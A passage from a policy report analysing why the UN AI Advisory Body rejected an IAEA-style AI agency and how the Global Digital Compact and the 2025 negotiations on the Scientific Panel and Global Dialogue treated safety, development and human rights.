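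| Possible function of an agency | Nearest equivalent in the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Develop standards and norms for AI safety | A standards exchange that registers existing standards and identifies gaps |
| Monitor AI systems that could threaten peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law | A scientific panel that assesses research, without monitoring particular systems |
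| Receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, and report serious breaches | Voluntary sharing of incidents at the policy dialogue, without investigation |
| Verify that states and others meet international obligations | None |
| Coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm | None |
| Promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI | The capacity development network and the global fund |

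The recommendations most resemble the agency on development and least resemble it on enforcement. They also separate goals that the agency would have combined. Its staff would have monitored threats to peace and grave breaches of human rights as a single task, and the same organisation would have promoted peaceful uses. A government that ignored its safety duties could therefore have needed help from the agency responsible for monitoring them. The list does not make that help conditional on meeting those duties, but an agency with both jobs could have done so.

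### The bodies that the members compared

The members doubted that any existing organisation could serve as a template. They preferred to first decide which functions AI governance needs and then learn from several institutions.

| Institution | What the members valued | Why AI is different, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections, monitoring, and technical help in exchange for safeguards | Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of the infrastructure |
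| CERN | Shared money, talent and equipment | Experimental physics can be centralised, while AI needs a more distributed approach |
| ICAO and the International Maritime Organization | Safety standards that national regulators apply | Transport technologies are well established, with civilian uses that are easy to separate from military ones |
| Financial Action Task Force | Peer review that damages the reputation of those who fail to comply | None given |
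| Financial Stability Board | Early warning of risks to the whole financial system | None given |
| IPCC | A shared scientific understanding that policy can build on | None given |

Neither of the two financial bodies rests on a treaty. The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money-laundering, and its recommendations have considerable force even though they are not law. ICAO's standards work through market access. An aircraft that takes off in New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because both countries rely on the same rules. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a country might refuse to admit systems from places that ignored agreed safety standards.

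The Advisory Body called ICAO and the Task Force "useful templates for AI", yet none of its seven recommendations includes peer review or a market restriction. This is a weakness in the argument. Both methods enforce rules without an inspectorate on the scale of the IAEA's, so the reasons against a large agency do not explain why the members left them out.

They also offered the history of chemical weapons as evidence that rules can grow stronger over time. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 followed the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspectors. The precedent offers limited comfort because this took 94 years, and armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War despite the Hague Conventions.

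### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material a bomb requires, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors check these against their own measurements. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect movements of material between visits. The Advisory Body counted 182 states that had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements of this kind.

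Some parts of AI can also be measured. Training one of the most advanced models takes many specialised chips in large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's leaders thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make an international authority workable. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but this would not show what the chips were doing, because training a model to read X-rays might look much the same from outside as training one to design pathogens. The inspector would also need records of the training run, which the company would have to keep and hand over.

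The nuclear comparison becomes much weaker once training ends, because a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". Inspectors also cannot recall a model once it is public, and Guterres said that powerful models were already available to the public.

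Danger is also harder to define for AI models than for nuclear material. Uranium enrichment is a physical quantity that two laboratories can measure and agree on. The danger of an AI model depends on what it can do, which testers discover by trying things. Finding that a model can help to build a weapon is good evidence that it is dangerous, but testers who find nothing may have tried the wrong things.

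The Advisory Body itself objected that AI is "an amorphous term" with extremely wide applications, but OpenAI's leaders wanted to inspect only the few projects above a high threshold. It also pointed out that the most powerful AI is spread across industry as well as states. That need not prevent inspections, since the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects industrial plants. The Advisory Body's best objection was that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas turning AI into a weapon "promises to be neither". An agency that watched the largest data centres could miss a group that secretly adapted a smaller model.

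The IAEA also has political limits, which part 4.E does not discuss. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept the full inspections required of other members. An AI agency with a similar exemption would inspect nearly everyone except the countries that build the most advanced systems. The IAEA also depends on the Security Council to act against serious violations, and the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions. Watson's *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed* had rejected the model by mid-2023. The model did not stop North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

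These difficulties are most serious for an agency meant to control every dangerous use of AI. They are less serious for one that would check the largest training runs, because those runs need hardware that is expensive and hard to conceal. The Advisory Body did not consider this narrower agency separately.

### When a stronger institution could become necessary

The members wrote that governments might have to consider a more robust institution if AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". They suggested three possible thresholds:

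- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which in September 2024 the members did not see in existing systems.

The second threshold is the most practical, because investigators can try to trace a system and report whether they succeeded. The first is much harder to judge. People who worry about loss of control would say the prospect already existed in 2024, while others would deny it until a system had escaped. The members did not say how to measure superintelligence or who would decide that a threshold had been crossed.

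Meeting one of the thresholds would not automatically trigger any action, because the Advisory Body left any decision to start a formal process to member states. Governments would then have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, recruit inspectors and give them rules to enforce. At least two of the thresholds would be met only after the threat had arrived, so they do not resolve the Advisory Body's own concern about acting too late.

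The members were also inconsistent about how firmly they committed to reconsidering their decision. They wrote in the main text that their calculations "will change" if risks grew more acute, but in the executive summary that they "may change".

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the Advisory Body, did not rule out a single AI agency when the report came out. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that the UN did not need an agency for now, but that the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that". The Advisory Body's members wanted others to study the possibility.

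### The small office in place of an agency

The Advisory Body called its proposed AI office the "glue" that would hold its other proposals together. A single office could support most of them at a lower cost than separate organisations. Because it would report to the Secretary-General, it would have connections across the UN without belonging to any one agency. It could start quickly by using the Secretariat's existing financial and administrative arrangements.

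The members also preferred something light because they thought technical breakthroughs would very probably transform AI, and an office could adjust to these more easily than an organisation whose powers were fixed in a treaty. At the launch, Artigas described the aim as staying agile, according to heise online's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*.

A box in the report lists what the office might produce in its first year, including a review of AI policies around the world and a map of the people and organisations involved. The office's staff would report to member states every quarter. A steering committee would also meet quarterly, led jointly by the office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's trade and development body. Some of the office's staff would be on loan from agencies like these.

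This office could have kept the UN better informed and reduced duplicated work, but it could not have replaced an agency in an emergency. If an AI system had caused a disaster in several countries at once, the office's staff could have contacted the right people and prepared a meeting, but they would have had no authority to investigate the developer or order anyone to switch the system off.

### Reasons that the members did not give

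Four other explanations are plausible. None appears among the reasons in the report, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

**Opposition from the great powers.** Lynch obtained a confidential paper that the United States had circulated to other governments at the UN. In it, US officials called any proposals for new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. They wanted the UN to strengthen its existing agencies, and did not accept that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI.

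This is good evidence that the United States would have opposed an agency, but weaker evidence that its opposition caused the decision. Lynch described the paper as a response to the Advisory Body's recommendations, and the members had already called an IAEA-style body premature by then. They went on to recommend a panel, a fund and several other things that the United States had called premature, so they were not simply following its wishes. They did lower their ambitions for the global fund. In March 2024, they asked for $10 billion to start it, and by September their estimate was at most $1 billion a year.

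China, by contrast, supported a central role for the UN. When talks on the Compact opened in April 2024, one of its diplomats said the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance". But China also wanted the process to respect national sovereignty, and according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), it worked with the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference in the same negotiations. Sending foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would probably have conflicted with those principles, but this is an inference, since neither account mentions a Chinese objection to an agency.

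The members' remark about limited "appetite" was probably a polite description of such attitudes, so this explanation overlaps with one that they did state. The US position has since hardened, and by 2025 the White House's science adviser was dismissing existential risk as an "ideological fixation", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* recounts. But in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Some governments do want a new intergovernmental organisation for AI, though this one is a Chinese initiative.

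**Rivalry among UN agencies.** UN-based diplomatic sources told Lynch of a "turf war" between Gill, who wanted a central role for the UN in AI governance, and agencies such as ITU and UNESCO, which said they were already doing what he proposed. In May 2024, while the Advisory Body was still at work, the agencies published their own study, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which covers the UN system's institutional models and their possible use for AI.

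Artigas was careful in public about rivalry with the agencies. At a press conference in August 2024, recorded in the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), she said the Advisory Body was not replacing the agencies' work and that she saw the UN in an "umbrella role". The proposed office, with its borrowed staff and shared steering committee, seems designed to reassure the agencies, and the terms of reference told the members to respect existing UN structures. Rivalry therefore probably affected the design of the office. There is less reason to think it stopped the Advisory Body from recommending an agency, since ITU and UNESCO do not inspect AI systems and would have lost little of their present work to a body that did.

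The report needed a majority consensus, but no member had to endorse every point. The members included executives from Google and OpenAI as well as academics, officials and campaigners. Artigas said that a co-chair sometimes had to act as a "referee". Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called it a "minor miracle" that the group had finished its report, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*.

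A proposal for a powerful agency could easily have failed in such a group because too many members disliked some part of it, but no vote, draft or statement by a member shows that this happened. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was one of the 39 members. It is unclear whether she defended her company's proposal, because the members did not publish their deliberations.

Governments were due to adopt the Compact in September 2024, the same month the Advisory Body would publish its final report. An early draft, dated 1 April, already included a scientific panel and a global fund. Proposals that fitted this text might be adopted within months, while an agency would have needed a separate treaty.

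Artigas described the two processes as parallel and said that the Advisory Body, as a body, was not aware of the talks on the Compact. She also said that it had shared a lot of information with member states. Fiona Alexander, a former US official, complained in CEPA's *UN Attempts AI Power Grab* that the Advisory Body's core proposals had "mysteriously appeared" in the Compact while its members were still debating them. The proposals did overlap, and the members admitted that they were thinking about what was possible within a year. The timetable probably discouraged them from proposing a treaty, even if nobody told them not to.

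At a conference in November 2024, Artigas, a member of the Advisory Body, argued that a new body would need a huge reorganisation and that existing agreements already covered many of the issues. She mentioned the Geneva Convention for defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*).

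Artigas's claim that existing institutions are enough goes further than the report's position that nobody had yet made the case for an agency, which new evidence could change. Her examples also leave out the subject that had led OpenAI to ask for an agency. The Geneva Conventions protect people in war, and an intellectual property organisation protects inventions and creative work, so neither would help much if a civilian AI system escaped its developer's control. The Advisory Body itself had written that no UN entity dealt with AI governance comprehensively.

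### The case that an agency was needed

Supporters of an agency can argue that competition discourages restraint. A company that delays a dangerous system may lose money to a less careful rival, and a country that restrains its companies may fall behind another. Each might accept restraint if it could be sure that the others were restrained too, but that requires someone to check. A dialogue cannot provide this assurance, because participants can claim anything about systems that nobody else has examined.

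If building an agency takes years and a disaster might happen quickly, governments should begin while the danger is still uncertain. They could start with a small group of inspectors, since only a few developers train the most advanced systems. The group could develop its methods as the technology changed.

The best reply is that an agency is only as strong as the states that join it. Without the United States and China, its inspectors would have worked only in countries where nobody was building the most advanced AI. In 2024, neither country showed much sign of being willing to admit them. A failed attempt at a treaty might also have used up the goodwill that governments needed to agree on a panel or a dialogue. Supporters had no good answer at the time, although this reply explains why an agency was unlikely without showing that it was unnecessary.

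Governments also had reason to be wary of the proposal from OpenAI's leaders, because it would have left the company's 2023 products largely alone. The leaders wanted strict control of future systems but thought the risks of existing ones were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Guterres told reporters in June 2023 that developers were the first to say AI needed regulation, but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean". The proposal could still have been good despite OpenAI's self-interest, but governments would have been unwise to let the company choose the threshold for strict control.

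### The case that even an office was too much

Other critics thought the Advisory Body had gone too far. Cameron Kerry, a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, responded to a leaked draft in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024). He distinguished global cooperation from global governance and argued that the countries and organisations already working on AI formed a flexible network. If one part failed, others could continue, and small groups of like-minded countries could move faster than a body of 193 members with very different interests.

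Kerry was not alarmed that the Group of Seven had taken the lead, since AI had advanced the most in its member countries and they had the most pressing need to act. He accepted that an AI office might help coordinate UN bodies, as long as it did not make policy. He wanted the UN to concentrate on giving more countries access to AI and to leave safety mostly to others.

Speed is a convincing reason to let small groups start, but the argument applies less to countries that live with the results. Kerry pointed out that 19 countries from the global South, including Brazil, Kenya and India, took part in at least one of the existing efforts. The Advisory Body's count of 118 countries outside the main initiatives already accounted for most of this participation. A country outside the network had no obvious way to object when a system built elsewhere harmed its people.

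Kerry's division of labour, with development at the UN and safety in smaller groups, would also have prevented any mandate from making one of these goals depend on the other.

Alexander was much harsher, calling the plan a "power grab" by UN headquarters, which she considered secretive and unfit to lead on digital policy. She thought the UN's specialised agencies were more open and already had a great deal of experience, and that a New York office would give authoritarian governments another chance to extend state control. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Lynch he was similarly concerned about concentrating governance functions in the Secretary-General's own office.

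This fear seems exaggerated, because the office's staff could not have written rules for states or companies, and the General Assembly would have controlled its budget. The complaint about process is harder to dismiss. Alexander pointed to the speed of the interim report and thought the Advisory Body had then ignored most of the feedback. Even without formal authority, the office could have influenced governments by drafting their papers and setting their agendas. Smaller delegations, with few AI specialists, would have relied on it the most.

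## What the Global Digital Compact kept, moved and dropped

While the Advisory Body worked on its report, governments negotiated their own texts on AI. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI and then the Compact, which took up several ideas that the Advisory Body was also recommending. One of the Compact's five objectives concerns the governance of AI. The other four concern digital divides, the digital economy, a safe online space that respects human rights, and data governance.

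### Two resolutions on AI before the Compact

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 other states backed it. The resolution is mainly about development, although the American delegate introduced it by noting the "many existential challenges" of AI, in the words of the United Nations summary. It treats safety as a means to development, with governments resolving to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI "to accelerate progress" towards the 2030 Agenda, which contains the SDGs.

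The wording on human rights is stronger. The Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. This resembles a condition, because a government that followed it would have to give up the benefits of such a system. But nobody is responsible for deciding which systems cannot comply, and a government that keeps using one faces no penalty.

China introduced Resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which passed on 1 July with over 140 sponsors and American support. It aims in particular to increase the technological capabilities of developing countries, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). In ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, the Chinese ambassador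 calls the American resolution "more general" and says his own focused on capacity-building.

The two resolutions settled much of the language but created no body. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" became the standard phrase for the AI that governments wanted, and the United States and China had both accepted development as a reason for the UN to address AI. Resolution 78/265 also covered only the non-military domain, as the Compact later did.

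### The negotiations from April to September 2024

Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the talks on the Compact. They circulated the first text, known as the zero draft, on 1 April and three revisions by mid-July. They put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline.

DENIC, which manages Germany's internet addresses, reported in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) that objections came from the European Union, the Group of 77 and more than ten states, including the United States and Russia. Western governments criticised the parts on data, AI and follow-up because these would create new institutions and processes.

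A fourth revision failed in the same way in late August, but for different reasons. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that Russia and some members of the Group of 77, including India and Iran, mainly opposed references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. According to Surasky's blog on the talks (2024), some objectors also wanted the Compact to mention a ban on unilateral coercive measures (sanctions) and to require technology companies to respect national laws.

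Governments had commented on more than 20 paragraphs of this draft, but the co-facilitators changed only one before sending the text to the summit without consensus. In a later post, Surasky (2024) called this "a terrible sign" and thought the Assembly might have to vote. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future on 22 September, the day of adoption, with Belarus and North Korea among the amendment's sponsors. The Assembly refused to take up the amendment and adopted the Pact, including the Compact.

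### What the drafts lost on safety

Most of the changes to the AI objective came before the first silence procedure. The table compares the zero draft (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024), the first revision (Digital Watch, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024), the second revision (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024) and the third revision (United Nations, *GDC Rev 3*, 2024).

| Draft | Safety among the general aims | Scientific panel | Meeting on governance | Money |
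|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Harmonise safety standards and risk management | Reports every six months, with early warning if necessary | Annual, with experts from AI safety institutes and others | Global fund with a $100 million target |
| Revision 1, May | Support interoperable safety standards and risk management | Reports at no fixed interval, and contributes to measures for reducing risk | Annual contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Global fund starting with $100 million |
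| Revision 2, 26 June | Same as in May | Annual reports, and help in identifying gaps in knowledge | Annual dialogue among member states | Global fund, no sum |
| Revision 3, 11 July | Share best practices and promote common understanding | Assessments, with no reporting schedule | Dialogue with governments and others, no set frequency | Options for financing |

The panel's early-warning task, its most useful one for anyone worried about catastrophe, appeared in only one draft. The zero draft would also have linked the UN dialogue to the AI safety summits by having participants promote safety standards developed at the summits. This could have given countries outside the main AI initiatives a way into those discussions. By June, the dialogue's stated purpose was to share "emerging best practices on AI governance", with no mention of safety.

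The wording on the UN's own role in AI governance also weakened, from "central" in April to "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July.

Western opposition to new institutions helps explain why the fund disappeared, and it fits the confidential American paper that had called such mechanisms premature. It does not explain why "safety standards" disappeared from the general aims, since those words created no institution. One guess is that the governments that ran the safety summits wanted to keep that work at the summits. Another is that developing countries feared rich countries would use safety standards to block their exports.

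One of the Compact's guiding principles also changed, though less noticeably. In May, the co-facilitators wrote that emerging technologies could "turbocharge development if they are safe, secure and trustworthy". In June, this became a statement that "Safe, secure and trustworthy emerging technologies" offer the same opportunities. The "if" had made the benefits depend on safety, at least as a statement of fact, while the later wording only describes the technologies that governments hope to have.

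### The AI objective, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraphs 50 to 63 of the final Compact set out the AI objective and closely follow paragraphs 49 to 62 of the July draft.

In the Compact's AI objective (paragraphs 50–55), governments first recognised the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach", with equal representation of all countries. In paragraph 51, they wrote that they urgently needed to assess and address AI's effects on sustainable development and on "the wellbeing and rights of individuals". This wording is broad enough to include catastrophic risk but does not mention it. The only specific harms mentioned in the objective are those to jobs and the environment, in paragraph 53.

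Under paragraph 52, governments must pursue AI's benefits and reduce its risks "in full respect of international law", including human rights law. Paragraph 54 refers to the UN's "important role", and paragraph 55 sets four aims: to assess where AI is heading, to make different countries' rules compatible, to build capacity, and to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". The mention of human oversight is the closest the objective comes to addressing loss of control, but it applies equally to routine checks, such as a clerk reviewing an automated decision on welfare payments.

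Governments acknowledged danger more directly in the Compact's introduction, where they recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". Similar words had opened the AI section of the zero draft, but the co-facilitators moved them to the introduction in May. The words now apply to all emerging technologies, and no body has the specific task of identifying the unknown risks.

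In paragraph 56 of the Compact, governments committed to establish a scientific panel, which would produce "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", and to start a global dialogue alongside existing UN meetings. They gave neither body power over companies or states. Paragraph 57 left the terms of both to another negotiation, with one co-facilitator from a developed country and one from a developing country.

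**Standards (58–59).** Governments called on the standards organisations to work together on AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". This is the only place in the objective where safety, development (as sustainability) and rights appear together as goals for the same work. The organisations remain free to decide how much weight to give each. Paragraph 59 adds that safe AI should protect linguistic and cultural diversity.

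On capacity-building, the Compact (paragraphs 60–62) encourages partnerships to train people and widen access to computing power, open training data and open AI models. Governments also promised to use existing UN programmes and to promote cooperation among developing countries. None of this help depends on testing models for safety or reporting accidents. The paragraphs don't distinguish between models by capability. Such conditions might be a pointless burden for a model that recognises crop diseases, but they are easier to justify for open access to much more capable models, which nobody can recall after release.

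**Money (paragraph 63).** In July, the co-facilitators only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". The final text, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces, requests that he develop them and requires him to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund. In return, supporters of a fund had to accept the word "voluntary", so no government would have to contribute.

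### Where the seven recommendations went

A version of the Advisory Body's final report leaked on 2 July, according to DENIC, so negotiators could read all seven recommendations before the official publication in September. The co-facilitators issued their third revision of the compact nine days after the leak.

| Recommendation | Place in the Compact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Paragraph 56(a) | Adopted, with less detail |
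| Policy dialogue | Paragraph 56(b) | Adopted, with less detail |
| Standards exchange | Paragraph 58 | Weakened to an appeal for cooperation |
| Capacity development network | Paragraphs 60–62 | Weakened to partnerships and existing programmes |
| Global fund | Paragraph 63 | Weakened to a request for financing options |
| Data framework | Paragraph 48 | Sent to a working group on data |
| AI office | Follow-up section (paragraph 72 in the July draft) | Widened to cover all digital technology |

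The Compact reflects every recommendation of the UN AI Advisory Body to some degree, but it omits several of the tasks they contained. The Advisory Body wanted its panel to issue ad hoc reports on new risks and quarterly digests on the SDGs, and the Compact requires neither. The most concrete safety task in the original plan was for governments to share information about serious AI incidents at the dialogue, but the Compact's AI objective does not mention incidents.

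The standards exchange lost the most. In paragraph 58, the Compact encourages the standards organisations to collaborate but does not assign anyone to keep a common register of definitions.

These changes also weakened the connections between the goals. The Advisory Body wanted its training centres to include safety testing and its fund to pay for testing tools, but the Compact's paragraphs on capacity-building and funding include neither. They mostly cover help with acquiring AI and contain little on how to check that it is safe.

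### Data and human rights outside the AI objective

The Advisory Body had argued that governments should develop rules for AI in step with rules for data. The Compact gives data governance its own objective, the fourth. In it, governments recognised that the growing use of data, "including in AI systems", could increase risks if privacy protection was inadequate. This links the two subjects, but most of the objective deals with data in general, such as statistics for tracking the SDGs and the flow of data across borders.

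The plan for data governance became less ambitious during the talks. In May, the co-facilitators proposed negotiations under the General Assembly to reach consensus by 2030 on common principles and standards. In June, they still proposed negotiations, but without the deadline. By July, they had settled on a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body that advises the Economic and Social Council.

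Under paragraph 48, this group discusses data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". It may recommend, but not impose, basic principles, ways of sharing the benefits of data, and options for moving data safely between countries. The Advisory Body's recommendation was about training data, but the group's remit mentions neither training data nor AI, so a delegate who wanted to raise the subject would first have to explain why it was relevant for development.

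The working group on data governance took shape in March 2025 with 27 state members and 27 members from outside government, according to IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established*. That balance is unusual for the UN, where states normally make the final decisions. In November 2025, the group's vice-chair described "steady and meaningful progress in laying the groundwork" (Kah, 2025). By its fifth meeting, in March 2026, the group was still working on the structure and content of its report, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*.

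A seventh meeting followed in September 2026. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, hosts the group. Its notice for the eighth meeting, *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, gives the dates as 4–5 November and the purpose as preparing the same report. The group still has time, because the Compact allows it to report as late as the Assembly session that runs until September 2027. But two years after the Compact, this part of the Advisory Body's plan had produced meetings and drafts but no agreed rules.

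The discussion did come to include AI. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, the group's first draft describes AI systems as dependent on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability" and calls for coordination between the two fields. The Partnership had written a brief for the group on where to include AI in its work, which suggests that the connection still needed advocates.

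The Compact covers human rights mainly under its third objective. There, governments promised to uphold international human rights law "throughout the life cycle of digital and emerging technologies", which covers AI from design to use. They also called on technology companies to assess the effects of their products on human rights and to provide remedies for abuses. These provisions are more specific than anything on rights in the AI objective, but the third objective does not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue.

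Successive drafts scaled back the practical help on human rights, along with the other institutions. Under the April zero draft, governments would ask the Secretary-General to propose a new advisory service on digital human rights. Under the May draft, they would support such a service inside the UN human rights office, with voluntary funding. Under the June draft, they would only "take note of" the office's efforts to set one up within its existing resources.

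### The financing report and the digital office after 2024

The Secretary-General delivered the funding proposals in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). They are meant to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. This gives donors a minimum to aim for, which is more useful than a general promise to close divides.

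However, paragraph 63 did not require the Assembly to choose any of the options. The UN's online tracker shows one milestone for the paragraph, the submission of the report, and marks it as completed. By that measure, the UN had done what governments asked even if no poor country received more computing power. The Compact does not commit anyone to pay any of the amount the Advisory Body had estimated was needed.

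The Compact's request for an office produced a more tangible result. The June 2024 draft would have committed governments to establishing a "lean office". The July text only asked the Secretary-General for a proposal, but in January 2025 the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies replaced the technology envoy's office. Its task is to coordinate the UN's work on all digital technologies, which is broader than the remit of the AI office the Advisory Body wanted. The Advisory Body had also suggested risk thresholds as an early priority, but the Compact does not suggest this for the new office.

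The office works on several of the goals that the Compact separates. It leads the UN's work on the financing options, and its website covers the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and an "AI Governance for Humanity Lab". In February 2026, it held a meeting on data commons to support the data working group (the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Submission to the CSTD 30 Request for inputs*). In September, it organised a day of events in New York on "science, policy, and capacity" in AI (the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*). The office can introduce experts on data to experts on AI risk, and is a likely reason if any now work together at the UN, but it cannot require the bodies they serve to act on what they learn.

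### What the non-military limit removes

In the June 2024 draft, the words "non-military domain" appeared in only a few paragraphs, including those on cybersecurity and safe AI. In July, the co-facilitators moved this limit to paragraph 4, where it applies to the whole Compact. They also dropped a reference to "international peace and security" from the paragraph on false and manipulated information.

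The limit excludes autonomous weapons, AI that selects targets and AI used to control nuclear forces. It therefore leaves out one of the harms that most worried the experts the Advisory Body surveyed. It may also leave out some catastrophic risks. If an army lost control of an AI system, the consequences could be as bad as if a company did, but only the company's system would clearly fall within the Compact.

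General-purpose models are harder to classify because the same model can help a hospital and an army. The Compact does not define the non-military domain. One reading is that a model falls within that domain until armed forces use it. A terrorist's use of a commercial model to design a pathogen would probably fall within it too, since neither the model nor the user belongs to a military. A government could still refuse to discuss details of a dangerous capability by claiming that they were a military matter.

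Other UN processes partly cover military AI. In the Pact for the Future, governments separately promise to keep assessing its risks. They also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, but according to DENIC, a round of those talks in August 2024 made no progress. Excluding military AI from the Compact may have been necessary for agreement, because major powers rarely accept outside scrutiny of their armed forces. But it also means the new panel and dialogue would have to address AI's dangers without considering some of its most dangerous uses.

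### Joined goals or a common cover

The Compact's principles are supposed to be "mutually-reinforcing", and most of its commitments are labelled with the SDGs they should serve, which on paper ties nearly everything in it to development. Both AI bodies are labelled "SDG 17", the goal on partnerships, and human oversight of AI is labelled "All SDGs". These labels give little guidance, because an official who must serve all 17 goals equally still doesn't know which task to do first. The Compact has no similar labels for human rights or catastrophic risk.

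The wording of the AI objective has the same emphasis. Countries are to build AI capacity and direct AI systems "toward the pursuit of sustainable development". The panel's task merely lists risk and opportunity together. The duty to respect human rights comes closest to a condition, since it limits how governments may pursue AI's benefits, but a government that ignores it loses no benefit.

The follow-up arrangements further divide the goals among UN bodies. The General Assembly handles the panel and the dialogue, and a commission in Geneva handles data. In the July draft, the Economic and Social Council and a forum on the SDGs review progress on development, while the Human Rights Council has a role in keeping the digital space safe and open. Governments formally bring these processes together only when they review the whole Compact. Until then, failure on one goal does not automatically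 affect work on another.

Keeping these goals separate had a practical benefit, because governments could accept a package whose parts they valued very differently. The July objections from Western states concerned new institutions, and the August objections concerned human rights and internet shutdowns. If the Compact had made capacity-building depend on human rights, the two disputes might have merged, and the AI panel could have been lost with the rest of the package. As a result of the separation, the Compact mainly collects different goals in one document, and development is the purpose its parts most often share. Governments could still have linked safety, rights and development more closely when they wrote the terms for the panel and the dialogue.

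## How the remit of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue was negotiated in 2025

In the Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the terms of both for later negotiation. In November 2024, the President of the General Assembly asked the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to lead the negotiation, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The talks opened on 17 January 2025 and ended on 26 August, when the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325.

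The two co-facilitators issued an outline in February, a zero draft in March and five revisions between May and August. Most of the meetings were for governments only. The calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists eight readings of the drafts, but only two sessions for companies, academics and campaigners. Those sessions lasted a couple of hours each, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

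On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out the fourth revision under a silence procedure and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one government evidently objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August and the final draft.

### What the governments wanted

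The Group of 77 and China was the largest bloc in the talks. Kenya negotiated for it, and Iraq delivered its speeches. In its opening statement in January, the Group of 77 (2025) concentrated on the digital divide and the SDGs and did not mention risk. In February, it proposed eight topics for the panel to study. Five concerned opportunities, two concerned governance, and one was "Potential risks of emerging systems". That topic is broad enough to include catastrophic risk, so the list shows the bloc's priorities more than it limits the panel. In March, the bloc asked that both bodies keep their focus on sustainable development.

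European governments put more weight on human rights and on the panel's independence. The five Nordic countries wanted human rights and the SDGs "at the core of both mechanisms", according to the *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (2025) from the Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN. They also wanted human oversight of AI systems to reduce safety and security risks. But they opposed policy recommendations from the panel and negotiated outcomes from the dialogue, so under their proposal neither body could have made safety rules.

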